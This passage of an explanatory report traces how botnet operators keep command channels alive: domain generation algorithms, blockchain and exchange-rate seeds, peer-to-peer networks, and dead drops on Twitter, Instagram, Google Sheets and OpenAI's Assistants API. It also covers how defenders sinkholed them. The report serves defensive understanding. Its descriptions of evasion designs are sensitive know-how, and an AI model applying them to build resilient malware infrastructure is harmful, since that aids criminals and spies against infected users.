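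Even with 97.6% accuracy, the process wrongly labelled 2.3% of legitimate names as malicious and missed 2.6% of the malicious ones. In a round the size of 2018's, these error rates would mean seizing about 20 innocent domains and leaving the operators with about ten malicious ones, any of which might let them send orders to the bots looking for it. The researchers could reduce these errors by having people check more names, but that would lose some of the time saved.

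### Detecting bots by their failed lookups

A company can find bots on its own network without knowing which DGA they use. The operator registers only a few of the generated names, so nearly all of a bot's lookups fail, and DNS returns NXDOMAIN, which means the name doesn't exist. People occasionally mistype an address, but they don't request hundreds of nonexistent names several times a day.

Conficker A made up to 2,000 failed lookups a day, because it tried 250 names eight times, and Conficker B made up to 3,000. Conficker C made at most 500 because it tried its names only once a day, which also made it less conspicuous. Pleiades, a detection system that Le Pochat and colleagues discuss, looks for patterns in these failures. It still works when registries block the names, because a blocked name fails the same way as one that never existed.

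Other detectors examine the names themselves, since random letters don't look like names people choose. This works less well against malware that builds names from words. Unit 42's *Rovnix and the Declaration Generation Algorithm* describes one family that apparently took its words from the US Declaration of Independence. Such names look more natural, but the lookups still fail if nobody has registered them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Dynamic Resolution* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, recommends looking for both failed lookups and random-looking names, and checking which program made the request. Hundreds of failed lookups are more suspicious if they don't come from a web browser.

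Failed lookups reveal a DGA only while it is running. Srizbi's bots did not need computed names until McColo went offline in November 2008, so anyone monitoring a network for failed lookups before then would have missed them.

DGAs remain in use and have spread from criminal botnets to espionage. The MITRE ATT&CK entry, last updated in May 2026, lists 24 malware families, tools and hacking groups that have used them, from Conficker to HiddenFace, a spying tool that security companies analysed in 2024 and 2025. The list does not measure how many infected machines use a DGA or how many of those machines defenders detect.

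According to the MITRE ATT&CK entry, registering every possible name would cost defenders too much to be practical. The Necurs and Avalanche takedowns avoided most of that cost by having registries block the names, but they still needed the seeds. The entry also reports that malware increasingly uses a seed that can differ for each copy. A defender who reverse-engineers one copy then learns only the names that copy will try, and has to recover the other seeds separately, sometimes from the bots' DNS traffic.

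## Domain generation from data nobody can predict

The defences against Conficker, Necurs and Avalanche all relied on knowing the seed in advance. Some operators prevented this by adding an input that does not exist until shortly before the bots need it, such as an exchange rate or a cryptocurrency payment. Defenders who reverse-engineer the malware still learn the procedure, but they cannot use it to work out next month's domains.

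Often, neither defenders nor the operator can predict the data. An operator who uses exchange rates, for example, has to wait for them to be published and then register a name before defenders do. An operator who uses their own payment as the seed avoids this problem, because they can choose a name and register it before making the payment that leads the bots to it.

### Ten days in control of Torpig

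In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) describe how their team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over Torpig, a botnet that stole bank logins and card numbers, by registering its command domains before its operators did. At the time, Torpig's bots found their command servers with a DGA seeded by the date. They computed one name a week and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz, in that order. If all three failed, they tried a name that changed daily, and then a few fixed ones.

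The operators usually registered the weekly .com name and occasionally the .net one, but had not bought all the names in advance. The researchers bought both names for the three weeks starting January 25, 2009. They used two registrars and two hosting companies so that one suspended account would not end the experiment. On January 31, they temporarily lost the .com name because of an abuse complaint and continued on the .net name.

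The operators already held the .biz names, and a bot that received no valid reply would have moved on to those, so the researchers' server had to answer as the real one would. It could do this because Torpig did not use signed commands and its encryption was weak. The server only acknowledged the bots' reports and never sent new settings, because the team could not foresee what a change might do to a machine such as a hospital's server.

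Each Torpig bot sent an identifier computed mainly from its hard disk, which let the researchers count machines as well as IP addresses. In ten days they saw 1,247,642 addresses but only about 182,800 infected machines. One machine used 694 addresses. Germany had twice as many addresses as the United States but fewer than half as many bots, because its internet providers reassigned addresses more often. Over a single hour, the two counts differed by only 1.3% on average. Hourly address counts are therefore a good guide to how many bots are online, at least when bots report as often as Torpig's did, every 20 minutes.

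The bots also sent the researchers stolen data, including logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. The researchers passed information to law enforcement and internet providers so they could warn the victims.

The researchers lost control of the botnet on February 4, with eleven days left on their domain names. Torpig had reached its victims through Mebroot, a program that hid on the machine and installed other malware. Mebroot contacted its own command servers every two hours and used much stronger encryption. Its operators used this second channel to send out a new version of Torpig that computed different names. Stone-Gross and colleagues did not know why the operators had waited so long.

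The takeover did little lasting damage to the botnet. In *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011) report that about 50,000 infected machines were online at once in November 2009, roughly as many as during the experiment. Torpig had also adopted Mebroot's encryption, which made its server harder to imitate. The researchers could not tell whether this change was a response to their work or a routine update.

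### One character from Twitter

The gang soon added an unpredictable seed to a different part of its operation, the script it planted on legitimate websites to infect new victims. The script computed a domain name and sent the visitor's browser there to pick up the malware. In May 2009, *Big up to torpig authors* (Biehn, 2009) quoted the Santa Barbara team's announcement that the script's seed now included one byte from Twitter's search trends as well as the date. According to MIT Technology Review's *Un equipo de investigadores logra secuestrar un botnet de tipo drive*, the byte was the second character of the day's most popular search term. Marco Cova, one of the researchers, pointed out that neither the criminals nor the defenders controlled it.

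*DGArchive* (Plohmann, 2015) lists Torpig's domain generation algorithm as one whose output nobody can compute in advance. That description fits the infection script, but not the date-based procedure the bots used to find their command servers during the takeover.

One character adds little uncertainty because a byte has only 256 possible values. Defenders could have computed every version of a future day's name in advance, a list about as long as Conficker A's. The popular search term also changed less than the gang might have hoped. Lamb (2009), in *Re*, a reply to Biehn, joked that a competing virus had spoiled the scheme, because "Swine Flu" had been at the top of Twitter's list for days.

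MIT Technology Review reports that the Santa Barbara team followed the script's steps, registered the day's names and temporarily diverted the traffic. By December, the gang had changed the script again. *Torpig Domain Generator* (hackerthedude, 2009) describes a version that used trends from two or three days earlier and changed names at least twice a day. The delay gave the gang time to register each name before the script began sending visitors to it, but everyone else had the same time. A security researcher put a tool online that displayed the current name and the two due in the next 24 hours.

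The criminals were evidently quick enough to keep the scheme running. Kaspersky (2010) found that they had used a similar calculation to register the names in advance, and counted 30,368 attempted downloads of such a script in December 2009.

### Bedep and the European Central Bank

Bedep, a botnet that made money from fraudulent advertising clicks in 2014 and 2015, used a much less guessable seed for its command channel. Gen Digital's *When Malware Authors Study Algebra* (2026) explains that Bedep's bots downloaded the euro exchange rates that the European Central Bank (ECB) publishes every working day. They used each Tuesday's rates for a week, starting on Thursday. In an example from April 2015, 31 currencies contributed and a different one affected each character of a domain name, so guessing one rate correctly would not help a defender who had the others wrong.

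The bots generated 50 .com names from each week's rates, in batches of 22 and 28, by repeatedly raising a number to a fixed power and keeping the remainder after division by a prime. For example, starting with 3, repeatedly squaring and keeping the remainder after division by 11 gives 3, 9, 4, 5, and then 3 again. Cubing instead of squaring gives the same four numbers in the order 3, 5, 4, 9.

Bedep's bots chose their own starting points and powers at random. They all computed the same 50 names, without duplicates, but tried them in different orders. Unlike Torpig's bots, which all tried the weekly .com name first, they did not all start with the same name. A defender who had the malware and the rates could still list all 50 names.

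Gen Digital reports that the operators registered names two to five days before using them. The shortest interval matches the two days between Tuesday's rates and Thursday's switch. The longer ones would make sense if the operators waited until later in the week to use some names.

Defenders also registered some names. The security company Arbor Networks ran a sinkhole for three days and saw connections from about 82,000 addresses. These may not represent 82,000 machines, because the number of addresses can differ from the number of machines, as it did with Torpig.

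### Payments that choose the name

The operators of Cerber, a family of ransomware, set its seed themselves through Bitcoin, a cryptocurrency whose blockchain is a public record of every payment. *Malware Coordination using the Blockchain*, by Pletinckx, Trap and Doerr, follows Cerber from July 2016 to October 2017.

Each copy of Cerber contained the address of a Bitcoin wallet. To give its bots a new domain name, the operator sent a small sum from that wallet to a newly created one. The first six characters of the new wallet's address became the domain name. Cerber used several endings at first, but only .top from December 2016. Within minutes, the operator sent the money back, minus a transaction fee, and never used the new wallet again. A defender could not insert a false name this way, because sending money from the original wallet requires its private key.

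The infected computer fetched the wallet's recent payments from a website that lists Bitcoin transactions, trying up to four such sites, so it did not need its own copy of the blockchain. It then looked up the domain name, which led to a proxy that forwarded the connection to Cerber's real server, hidden on the Tor network.

Cerber did not produce the failed lookups that give away other DGAs, because its bots obtained a single name that the operator had already registered and found it on the first attempt. If a registry removed the current name, lookups would fail only until the next payment replaced it.

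In the first two weeks of June 2017, one wallet made seven of these exchanges at irregular intervals. Some domain changes coincided with defenders blocking the old domain or the server behind it. Others must have been planned, since the operators had sometimes registered the new domain days before making the payment.

Doki, malware that attacked cloud servers, used another cryptocurrency. According to MITRE ATT&CK, it combined a DGA based on the Dogecoin blockchain with DynDNS, a dynamic DNS service that lets customers quickly change the address behind a name. Doki and Cerber each used a blockchain to work out a domain name, unlike later malware that reads a server's address directly from a transaction.

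### The race to register

The contest depends on when each side can first work out a name:

| Seed | Operator can compute the name | Defenders can compute the name | Bots start using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (Conficker) | Months ahead | Months ahead, once they have the malware | On that date |
| Twitter trends (the infection script of December 2009) | When the trends appear | When the trends appear | Two or three days later |
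| Exchange rates (Bedep) | On Tuesday | On Tuesday | On Thursday |
| Bitcoin payment (Cerber) | Before making the payment | When the payment appears | As soon as they read the payment |

With Bedep, both sides start at the same moment, but the operator needs only one name and the defenders need all 50. Stone-Gross and colleagues put the 2009 price of a .com name at $5 to $10 a year. At that price, the operator would spend up to $10 a week and the defenders $250 to $500. A security company could afford that, unlike the $91.3 million to $182.5 million a year that they calculated for Conficker C. Registering every name within two days, every week, would be harder than paying for them.

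A registry that can block names immediately largely removes the operator's advantage. All of Bedep's names ended in .com, so one registry could compute the list on Tuesday and withhold every unregistered name. Even if the operator had already bought some, the registry could put them on hold before Thursday.

This would work only if the registry had agreed in advance to block names that nobody could list yet. A registry that required a court order would need one covering whatever names the procedure produced each week. Arbor's sinkhole shows that defenders could obtain some of Bedep's names in time, but it doesn't show that anyone blocked a full week's list.

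Cerber's operators had the advantage over even a fast registry because they already owned each domain name by the time a payment revealed it. The registry could only react, and the operators could then switch to another name by making another payment. In June 2017, each switch cost 0.002 bitcoin in fees, a few dollars at the time.

Still, the bots followed one name at a time, and anyone who knew the wallet could see each new name as soon as the bots did. A registry that watched the wallet and acted within the hour could have kept the bots disconnected much of the time. That would have hurt a ransomware business, whose victims need to reach the payment page. But Cerber's domain names lasted more than two weeks on average, so defenders were evidently reacting far more slowly.

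### What the bots still needed

Bots that use an unpredictable seed depend on the outside source they fetch it from. Twitter could have changed or withdrawn the service that supplied the trends. The ECB, however, would not have published false exchange rates to mislead a botnet, and blocking its website would have inconvenienced legitimate users. The bots' visits were also difficult to detect. Gen Digital says that a network alarm written to catch them went off constantly because people were checking exchange rates.

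Cerber depended on four websites that listed Bitcoin transactions. Nobody could erase the payments from the blockchain, but if all four sites had refused requests about the operator's wallets, infected computers could not have found a new domain name that way. Malware with a DGA often has no second route to fall back on. Of the 40 DGA families that Plohmann examined, 28 had no other method in real use.

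The domain name still depended on a registry, and the bots still needed a working server behind it. Tor concealed Cerber's main server, so defenders targeted the proxies in front of it. Pletinckx and colleagues counted 440 proxy addresses in 77 networks. The proxies stayed online for an average of 38 hours, though the time varied greatly between networks, and the operators placed more of them in networks that were slow or inconsistent about removals. The proxies held no important data and were cheap to replace.

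Cerber's activity declined from July 2017. On September 29, three rounds of transfers emptied the control wallets in just over an hour and sent the remaining money to two new accounts. Until then, differences between the campaigns had suggested that separate groups might be running them. The shared transfers pointed to a single operator, who had apparently closed the system down.

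## Peer-to-peer command networks

Every method described so far leads bots to a server, usually through a domain name that a registry can withdraw. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots contact one another and pass along the operator's commands, as machines infected with Conficker C could in 2009. No single domain or server connects the whole botnet to its operator, so defenders who want to cut it off have to attack the protocol, the rules by which bots find one another and exchange messages.

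### How a command spreads without a server

Each bot keeps a peer list of other bots' addresses. The malware comes with a few starting addresses. The bot periodically contacts machines on its list, drops those that no longer answer and asks others for more addresses. In *SoK* (2013), Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues compared the main peer-to-peer botnets of the preceding years and found that most contacted their peers at a fixed interval, which ranged from 30 seconds in one family to 40 minutes in another.

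The operator has to give a new command to only a few bots. Others collect it when they next check in and can then pass it on. If the botnet uses signed commands, each bot verifies the signature before obeying, so it doesn't matter which machine delivered the command.

Home routers and office firewalls usually let the computers behind them open connections to the internet but block connections from outside. A bot behind one can ask other bots for commands, but they can't contact it first. The network therefore depends on the minority of bots that outsiders can reach, which researchers sometimes call super peers.

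Suppose bots A and B are reachable, and bot C, which is behind a home router, has both on its peer list. The operator gives a signed command to A. B collects it from A, and C collects it from whichever it contacts next. If an internet provider disconnects A, C can still get commands from B, along with the address of another bot to replace A.

Many of these botnets also kept some ordinary servers, for instance to collect stolen data. According to Rossow and colleagues, shutting down these servers usually achieved little, because the operator could use the peer network to direct the bots to replacements.

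The first version of Storm, which appeared in January 2007, joined Overnet, an existing file-sharing network, and used its distributed hash table, a directory that the participants store jointly. The machines with identifiers closest to an entry's key store that entry. Storm's bots computed the current keys from the time and looked them up, much as bots with a domain generation algorithm (DGA) compute domain names. Researchers who worked out the calculation showed that they could give their own machines identifiers close to those keys and intercept the lookups.

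Later botnets in the comparison mostly passed messages from neighbour to neighbour instead, but the older idea has not disappeared. iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs* reports that Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, used the distributed hash table of the file-sharing network BitTorrent as one of its channels until the security company CrowdStrike and Google cut it off in 2026.

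### What bots have to accept from strangers

Rossow and colleagues identified two inherent weaknesses of the peer-to-peer design. Bots must cooperate with other machines, and they can't verify that those machines are bots. Verification would require a central authority to vouch for each peer, which is hard to combine with a network that organises itself. A defender can therefore join the network as a peer by writing a program that follows the protocol.

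Signing commands stops a defender from forging orders, but a defender who controls which machines a bot contacts can still keep genuine orders from reaching it. Some botnets also accepted old signed commands when someone resent them, because nothing in the messages showed that they were out of date.

The researchers modelled a peer-to-peer botnet as a graph, with an arrow from one machine to another if the first has the second on its peer list. Defenders have sinkholed the botnet when every active bot has an arrow to at least one sinkhole and no arrow to any other machine it could reach. To do this, they announce the sinkholes to as many bots as possible, then delete or overwrite the other entries on the bots' peer lists. They also have to keep the bots from switching to a backup channel.

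In the example above, defenders could isolate C by replacing A and B on its list with a sinkhole. Unless C has a backup channel, the isolation is permanent, because no other bot can contact it to offer a new address. A is harder to isolate because it is on B's list, so B can contact it and supply new addresses even if defenders empty A's own list. When Rossow and colleagues tried isolating single bots in live botnets, the reachable ones recovered quickly, so a lasting takedown has to deal with them together.

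Defenders could also split the network into disconnected pieces without adding sinkholes. The operator then has no conspicuous sinkhole to attack, but the defenders also lose contact with the bots, so they can't count them or warn their owners. The researchers considered this a last resort.

### How the botnets of 2012 compared

Four families of peer-to-peer malware were still active in November 2012, divided into eleven separate networks. Rossow and colleagues first measured the networks' size with a crawler, which requests addresses from one bot, then from the bots at those addresses, and so on. For seven networks they also used a sensor, a machine that gets onto many bots' peer lists and waits for bots to contact it.

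In 24 hours, the crawler found 22,351 addresses in the larger of the two networks built by Sality, a family that installs other malware on infected machines, while the sensor recorded 912,090. Sality's bots gave out only one address per request and listed only reachable machines, so the crawler missed nearly all the bots behind routers. Only 8,244 addresses answered the crawler, fewer than 1% of the number the sensor recorded, so the group of bots holding the network together was evidently very small.

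The researchers then built prototype sinkholing attacks and tried them on the live botnets, without attempting a full takedown:

| Family | Addresses seen in 24 hours | What happened to peer lists | Backup channel | Difficulty of sinkholing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | 15,017, by crawler only | One message could replace the whole list | A fast-flux domain | Relatively easy |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 | About 1.4 million over four networks | Bots preferred the newest entries, so sinkholes needed constant announcements | None built in | Feasible |
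| Zeus, peer-to-peer version | 193,495 | One message could change at most ten entries, and bots blocked addresses that sent too many requests | Fixed addresses, then a DGA | Difficult |
| Sality | 912,090 and 95,809 in two networks | Bots kept peers with a good record | None built in | Difficult |

These are counts of addresses, not machines. Zeus bots had unique identifiers, and the same sensor recorded only about 140,000 of those.

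Sality protected its peer lists with reputation scores. A peer's score rose when it answered correctly and fell when it didn't, and bots overwrote only entries with low scores. The researchers' sinkhole earned a high score by following the protocol strictly, and bots then recommended it to many machines behind routers. Removing the genuine peers was harder. The researchers found a flaw that let them invalidate even well-rated entries, but it worked only on reachable bots.

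Resistance to sinkholing did not determine how long a botnet lasted. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived families even though a sinkholing prototype could completely overwrite its peer lists. Researchers sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, but a third appeared that worked in much the same way.

In 2017, an FBI-led police operation went beyond technical measures to stop the rebuilding, combining another sinkhole with the arrest of Pyotr Levashov. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies Levashov as the main person behind Kelihos and two predecessors, Storm and Waledac. Every version of Kelihos used signed commands, which neither predecessor had. Signing closed off the easiest way for defenders to give the bots orders, but the operator left the peer lists exposed.

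### Gameover Zeus and its second channel

The peer-to-peer version of Zeus, usually known as Gameover Zeus, stole banking logins and installed Cryptolocker, a type of ransomware. The FBI estimated that it caused more than $100 million in losses. *Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets*, by Andriesse, Rossow and Bos, reports that Gameover Zeus had survived several intensive sinkholing efforts by 2014.

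Its backup channel made a lasting takedown difficult. If a bot could not update itself or its settings for seven days, it tried a set of fixed addresses and then a DGA that produced 1,000 domain names a week. The operators could register one of those names and use it to give the bot a fresh peer list. Defenders who captured only the peer network might therefore keep it for little more than a week. Blocking only the domain names would have achieved even less, since the bots didn't need them while the peer network worked. Rossow and colleagues concluded in 2013 that defenders would need to coordinate with several domain registries while attacking the peer lists.

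The US Justice Department and its partners took control of the GameOver Zeus botnet on May 30, 2014. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes how researchers reverse-engineered its domain generation algorithm (DGA) and produced two lists of names to sinkhole, one for the Russian ending .ru and one for the other endings. The botnet generated 1,000 names a week, or about 52,000 a year, fewer than even the first version of Conficker. The defenders also spread their own peer list through the botnet, which directed the bots to replacement servers and kept the operators from introducing new peers. At the same time, partners took the operators' servers offline to keep them from regaining control in the first few hours.

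Sending unsolicited messages to victims' computers raises legal and ethical questions, and Rossow and colleagues had called for a debate on how far authorities may go. In the Gameover Zeus case, a federal court in Pittsburgh authorised the redirection. The order let the FBI collect the addresses of infected computers and share them with organisations that could help the owners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The FBI did not access the contents of the computers. Prosecutors also charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian whom they accused of helping to run the botnet.

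By July, all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with the substitute server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. The number of infected computers had fallen by 31%, leaving more than two thirds still infected. The Justice Department put the original number at 500,000 to 1 million, while CrowdStrike counted more than 2 million after removing duplicate identifiers and addresses.

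### The Sality disruption of 2026

Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files, and its peer-to-peer version followed in early 2008. Its only function was to install other malware. The operator sent the bots either the malware itself or a signed list of web addresses from which to download it. These downloads stole passwords, sent spam and attacked websites. On February 25, 2022, a day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the operator used the botnet to flood a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv.

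On August 31, 2026, CrowdStrike, law enforcement agencies and other partners cut off both of Sality's remaining networks. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) puts the number of infected machines at more than 15,000. To keep the network running, a Sality bot checks every 40 minutes whether the super peers on its list still respond, and eventually removes those that don't. CrowdStrike interfered with these checks so that the entries for genuine super peers became invalid, then inserted sinkholes into the emptied lists.

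CrowdStrike started with the super peers, because they carried commands to the other bots. It could not contact most of those other bots directly, since they were behind routers or firewalls. It had to wait for them to contact a sinkhole during their regular checks, and then cleared their peer lists too. In 2013, Rossow and colleagues found no way to remove a well-rated peer from such a bot's list. CrowdStrike has not published details of how it overcame this. Tillmann Werner, a CrowdStrike researcher who worked on both the 2013 comparison and the new operation, called the operation the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

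Changing the peer lists did not erase download addresses that the bots had already received, so the defenders also had to disable those addresses to stop isolated machines from fetching new malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that US agencies seized domains while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others hosted in Europe. The botnet had no central command server, but it still used ordinary web servers that police could target. The operator could have replaced these servers if the peer network had still been working.

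### Why Sality lasted 23 years

The peer-to-peer design can account for only the last 18 of those years. It protected Sality from the loss of any one server, and the reputation scores made the botnet harder to sinkhole than most peer-to-peer botnets. Sality also lasted because people copied infected programs onto USB drives and shared folders, which kept carrying the virus to new machines without any work by the operator. CrowdStrike's *Who is Salty Spider (Sality)?* adds that the botnet grew again from the summer of 2017 after it began exploiting EternalBlue, a flaw in Windows.

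Sality was also cheap to run. For its last eight years, it mainly distributed EggJagger, which waits for a victim to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the operator's. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole at least 12.1 million rubles, about $150,000, though the same coins would have been worth around 147 million rubles at their peak in January 2025. That could support one person with few expenses. Stealing so little may also have made Sality a less urgent target than Gameover Zeus, but Europol, the European Union's police agency, had supported work against its infrastructure since 2017, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026).

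By the time of the operation, the botnet had shrunk to 15,000 machines. Europol says the operator had access to up to one million at its peak. In 2011, Sality scanned the internet for telephone systems to break into, using about three million IP addresses over 12 days (Dainotti, 2012, *Analysis of an Internet-wide Stealth Scan from a Botnet*). None of these accounts explains the decline, but owners must have replaced many old Windows computers in the meantime. Europol also links more than 11 million IP addresses to Sality over its lifetime, which *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) mistakenly gives as the number of infected devices.

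Sality's peer-to-peer design protected it from server seizures but left its operator unable to repair it. CrowdStrike argues that an updated version would have split the botnet, because it would have had to compete with the old one for the same program files. Sality's history supports this. Its fourth version fixed a serious flaw in how the third downloaded files, but the two could not communicate, and in November 2012 the older network still had more than nine times as many addresses. Because there was no central server to seize, defenders had to find weaknesses in the protocol. Once they found one, they could take as long as they needed to prepare, because the operator had no practical way to fix it on machines already infected.

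CrowdStrike considers the botnet irrecoverable. That is plausible for the existing bots as long as the sinkholes keep running and no other malware on the machines gives the operator a way back in. Rossow and colleagues had warned about the risk from other malware, because Sality could have installed a program that could download replacements. The operator could also build a new botnet, as Levashov did after losing the first versions of Kelihos. Police announced no arrests and did not name the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia.

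The infected machines still need cleaning. Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to identify them and notify their owners. Until someone removes Sality, infected files can presumably keep spreading it. Malware that Sality installed before the operation is also still active, and EggJagger can replace the address in a victim's next payment without new commands.

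## Command channels on social media and cloud services

Using an account on a popular website as a command channel takes much less effort than designing and maintaining a peer-to-peer network. The website's owner runs the servers, and the account is often free, but the botnet's operator depends on a company that can close the account.

Some operators use a social media or cloud account to post the address of a command server, usually disguised, and the bots read the post to learn where to connect. Researchers call such a post, profile or file a dead-drop resolver, after the hiding places where spies leave messages for one another. Other operators run no command server of their own. They write orders in a document or message on the service, and the bots leave their replies and stolen data there too.

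Deleting a dead drop doesn't affect bots that already have the server's address, so defenders need to disable the server as well. If the service carries the orders itself, closing the account cuts the bots off immediately, and the company that runs the service may have records of which machines were using the account.

Razy, a family of Windows malware, used a simple dead drop. *Enhanced Web Application Security Through Proactive Dead Drop Resolver Remediation* (Fuller, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains that Razy's author posted a line of text on X, formerly Twitter, that began with five closing brackets. The malware fetched the post, removed the brackets and decoded the rest to get the command server's address. The address was encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

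### Dead drops on Twitter and Instagram

In August 2009, Jose Nazario of Arbor Networks was investigating attacks that had knocked Twitter offline when he found an account posting what looked like gibberish. The posts were encoded web links, which bots followed to download new commands or malware. Peters (2009), in *Who Are These Followers and Followees of the Twitter Botnet*, calls this the first known botnet run through a micro-blog. It had only a couple of hundred bots, mostly in Brazil, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hacker used Twitter to control infected PCs*.

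The operator used the same account name on two other services, Jaiku and Tumblr. SonicWall's *New Botnet controlled via Twitter* (2009) reports that all three companies had suspended its accounts by August 18, five days after Nazario's discovery. Symantec (2009) found that the malware read the Twitter feed only once. The suspensions would therefore have stopped newly infected computers from getting further malware, but they came too late for those that had already downloaded it.

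The malware always looked for the same account name, so each company had only one account to suspend. HAMMERTOSS, a spying tool that FireEye discovered in early 2015, looked for a different Twitter account every day. FireEye attributed it to APT29, a hacking group it suspected was sponsored by the Russian government. According to FireEye's *HAMMERTOSS* (2015), the malware computed the day's account name from the date, much as Conficker computed domain names. The group registered an account only when it had something to send. On other days the malware found no account and tried again the next day.

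When the account existed, it contained a tweet with a link and a hashtag. The link led to a picture, in one case on the software-hosting site GitHub, with encrypted commands added after the end of the image data. The hashtag specified where in the file the commands began and supplied the last part of the decryption key. The rest of the key was in the malware. Some commands were to upload stolen files to a cloud storage account.

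The HAMMERTOSS malware used Twitter as a dead drop, GitHub to deliver orders and a storage service to collect data. Twitter could see a short tweet, and GitHub an ordinary-looking picture. To read an order, an investigator needed the tweet, the picture and a copy of the malware.

Defenders with a copy of the malware could also list the account names for any future day. Only Twitter could register those names, so it could have blocked a year's worth without the negotiations that Conficker required. But FireEye reports no such action, and one of the accounts was still active when it published its report. Removing the accounts might not have achieved much anyway. A second version of HAMMERTOSS used a fixed web address instead of Twitter, and FireEye thought the group kept HAMMERTOSS as a backup in case defenders found its two main tools.

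In 2017, the Slovak security company ESET described a dead drop on a page that the operators did not own. Turla, another hacking group with suspected links to Russia, had made a malicious Firefox extension that read the comments under a photo on Britney Spears's Instagram account. The extension computed a number from each comment and compared it with a number in its code. When the two matched, it picked certain characters out of the comment to form a shortened link, which led to the command server.

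To other readers, the comment looked like a clumsy compliment from a fan. Instagram could delete it without affecting the singer's account, but only after someone had identified it. ESET found that the link had received only 17 visits and suspected that Turla was running a test. ESET also expected the extension to stop working because Firefox was about to remove features it relied on.

Dead drops have appeared on many other sites. MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Service* lists malware and hacking groups that have used YouTube, Facebook, the text-sharing site Pastebin and Microsoft's TechNet site for IT professionals.

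### Orders in a spreadsheet

Most cloud services have an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that a program can send directly without opening a web page. GRIDTIDE, a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a machine), used the Google Sheets API. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) attributes GRIDTIDE to a group with suspected links to China that mainly targeted telecommunications companies and governments.

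The operators wrote each order into the first cell of a Google Sheets spreadsheet. The malware checked that cell every second, carried out any order it found, and replaced the order with a report of success or failure. After 120 checks without an order, it checked only once every five to ten minutes. The operators and the malware exchanged files through the cells below, and a separate cell held a description of the infected machine. Google Sheets was working normally, so Google had no security flaw to fix.

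Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, discovered GRIDTIDE's command channel by analyzing a suspicious program it had detected on a customer's server, not by noticing strange spreadsheets. By February 18, 2026, Google had confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries and suspected infections in at least 20 more.

That month, Google closed the attackers' cloud projects, disabled their accounts and revoked their access to the spreadsheets. The group also had ordinary infrastructure, including a VPN connection apparently used since July 2018, so Google and its partners disabled the known servers and sinkholed current and past domains. Google also notified the victims. It expects the group to work hard to rebuild, but not to easily replace what took years to establish. Google notes that GRIDTIDE could use another company's spreadsheets in the same way.

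### SesameOp and OpenAI's Assistants API

In July 2025, Microsoft was investigating intruders who had been inside an organisation's network for several months. It found a backdoor that exchanged messages with its operators through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building customised AI assistants. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) concludes that the backdoor's purpose was long-term espionage.

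SesameOp used OpenAI's service only to store and pass on messages and, unlike some malware, never queried a language model. The malware retrieved the list of assistants in the operators' account and read each one's description. Depending on the description, it either waited or collected an encrypted command from a stored message. After collecting a command, it deleted the message and the assistant, ran the command on the infected machine, and posted the encrypted result. It then created a new assistant, labelled to show the operators that a result was ready.

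OpenAI's systems stored the infected machines' names in an easily reversible encoding, but the orders and results were encrypted. The malware contained the private key for decrypting orders, so an investigator with a copy of the malware could have read any orders that remained in the account. It contained only a public key for the results, which could encrypt but not decrypt them.

Every copy of the malware also had to carry a valid API key, which identified the account and gave defenders an easy way to trace the channel once they had a copy. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled a key and an account that it believed the operators had used. The account had made only a limited number of API calls and had used no other OpenAI models or services. OpenAI already planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026.

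### Why blocking the whole service is difficult

A company could have stopped GRIDTIDE by blocking Google Sheets, or SesameOp by blocking OpenAI's API, but its employees and software may need those services.

Network owners also struggle to block only the malicious traffic. The connections are encrypted, so a firewall may be able to detect that a machine contacted Google but not which spreadsheet it opened. Fuller and colleagues point out that every visitor has to use the same protocols, so even the service's owner cannot easily recognise malware from the connection alone.

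A company can learn more by checking which of its programs are connecting. Microsoft published a search that lists the programs contacting OpenAI's API. Google Threat Intelligence Group published one that looks for certain requests to Google Sheets from anything other than a web browser. Such a request would be suspicious from a telecommunications server that has no reason to use spreadsheets. Plenty of legitimate software also uses these APIs, so someone has to examine the results.

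Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) advises organisations to decide whether to block, flag or allow each high-risk service based on how much they need it. An office that never uses Pastebin can block it with little disruption. If a service is essential, defenders depend much more on its owner to find and close the malicious accounts.

### How much malware uses these services

Recorded Future found that at least 25% of more than 400 malware families had abused legitimate services over two years, according to SC Media's *Web services increasingly leveraged in malware attacks*. Pastebin was the most abused storage site, and Telegram was the most abused messaging app.

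*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Yao, Fuller and colleagues, 2023) counted individual malware files instead of families, using 1,000 Windows samples chosen at random from each of three years. The share that communicated only with legitimate web services rose from 5.3% in 2020 to 17.3% in 2022. Very few samples used both web services and the attackers' own servers.

The researchers then added 7,000 samples that a security company suspected of abusing web services. Among the full 10,000, they confirmed that 893 samples from 97 families abused a total of 29 services. These figures cover much more than command channels. The most common abuse was downloading a program from Google Drive and running it, and some samples only used a website to look up the infected machine's IP address.

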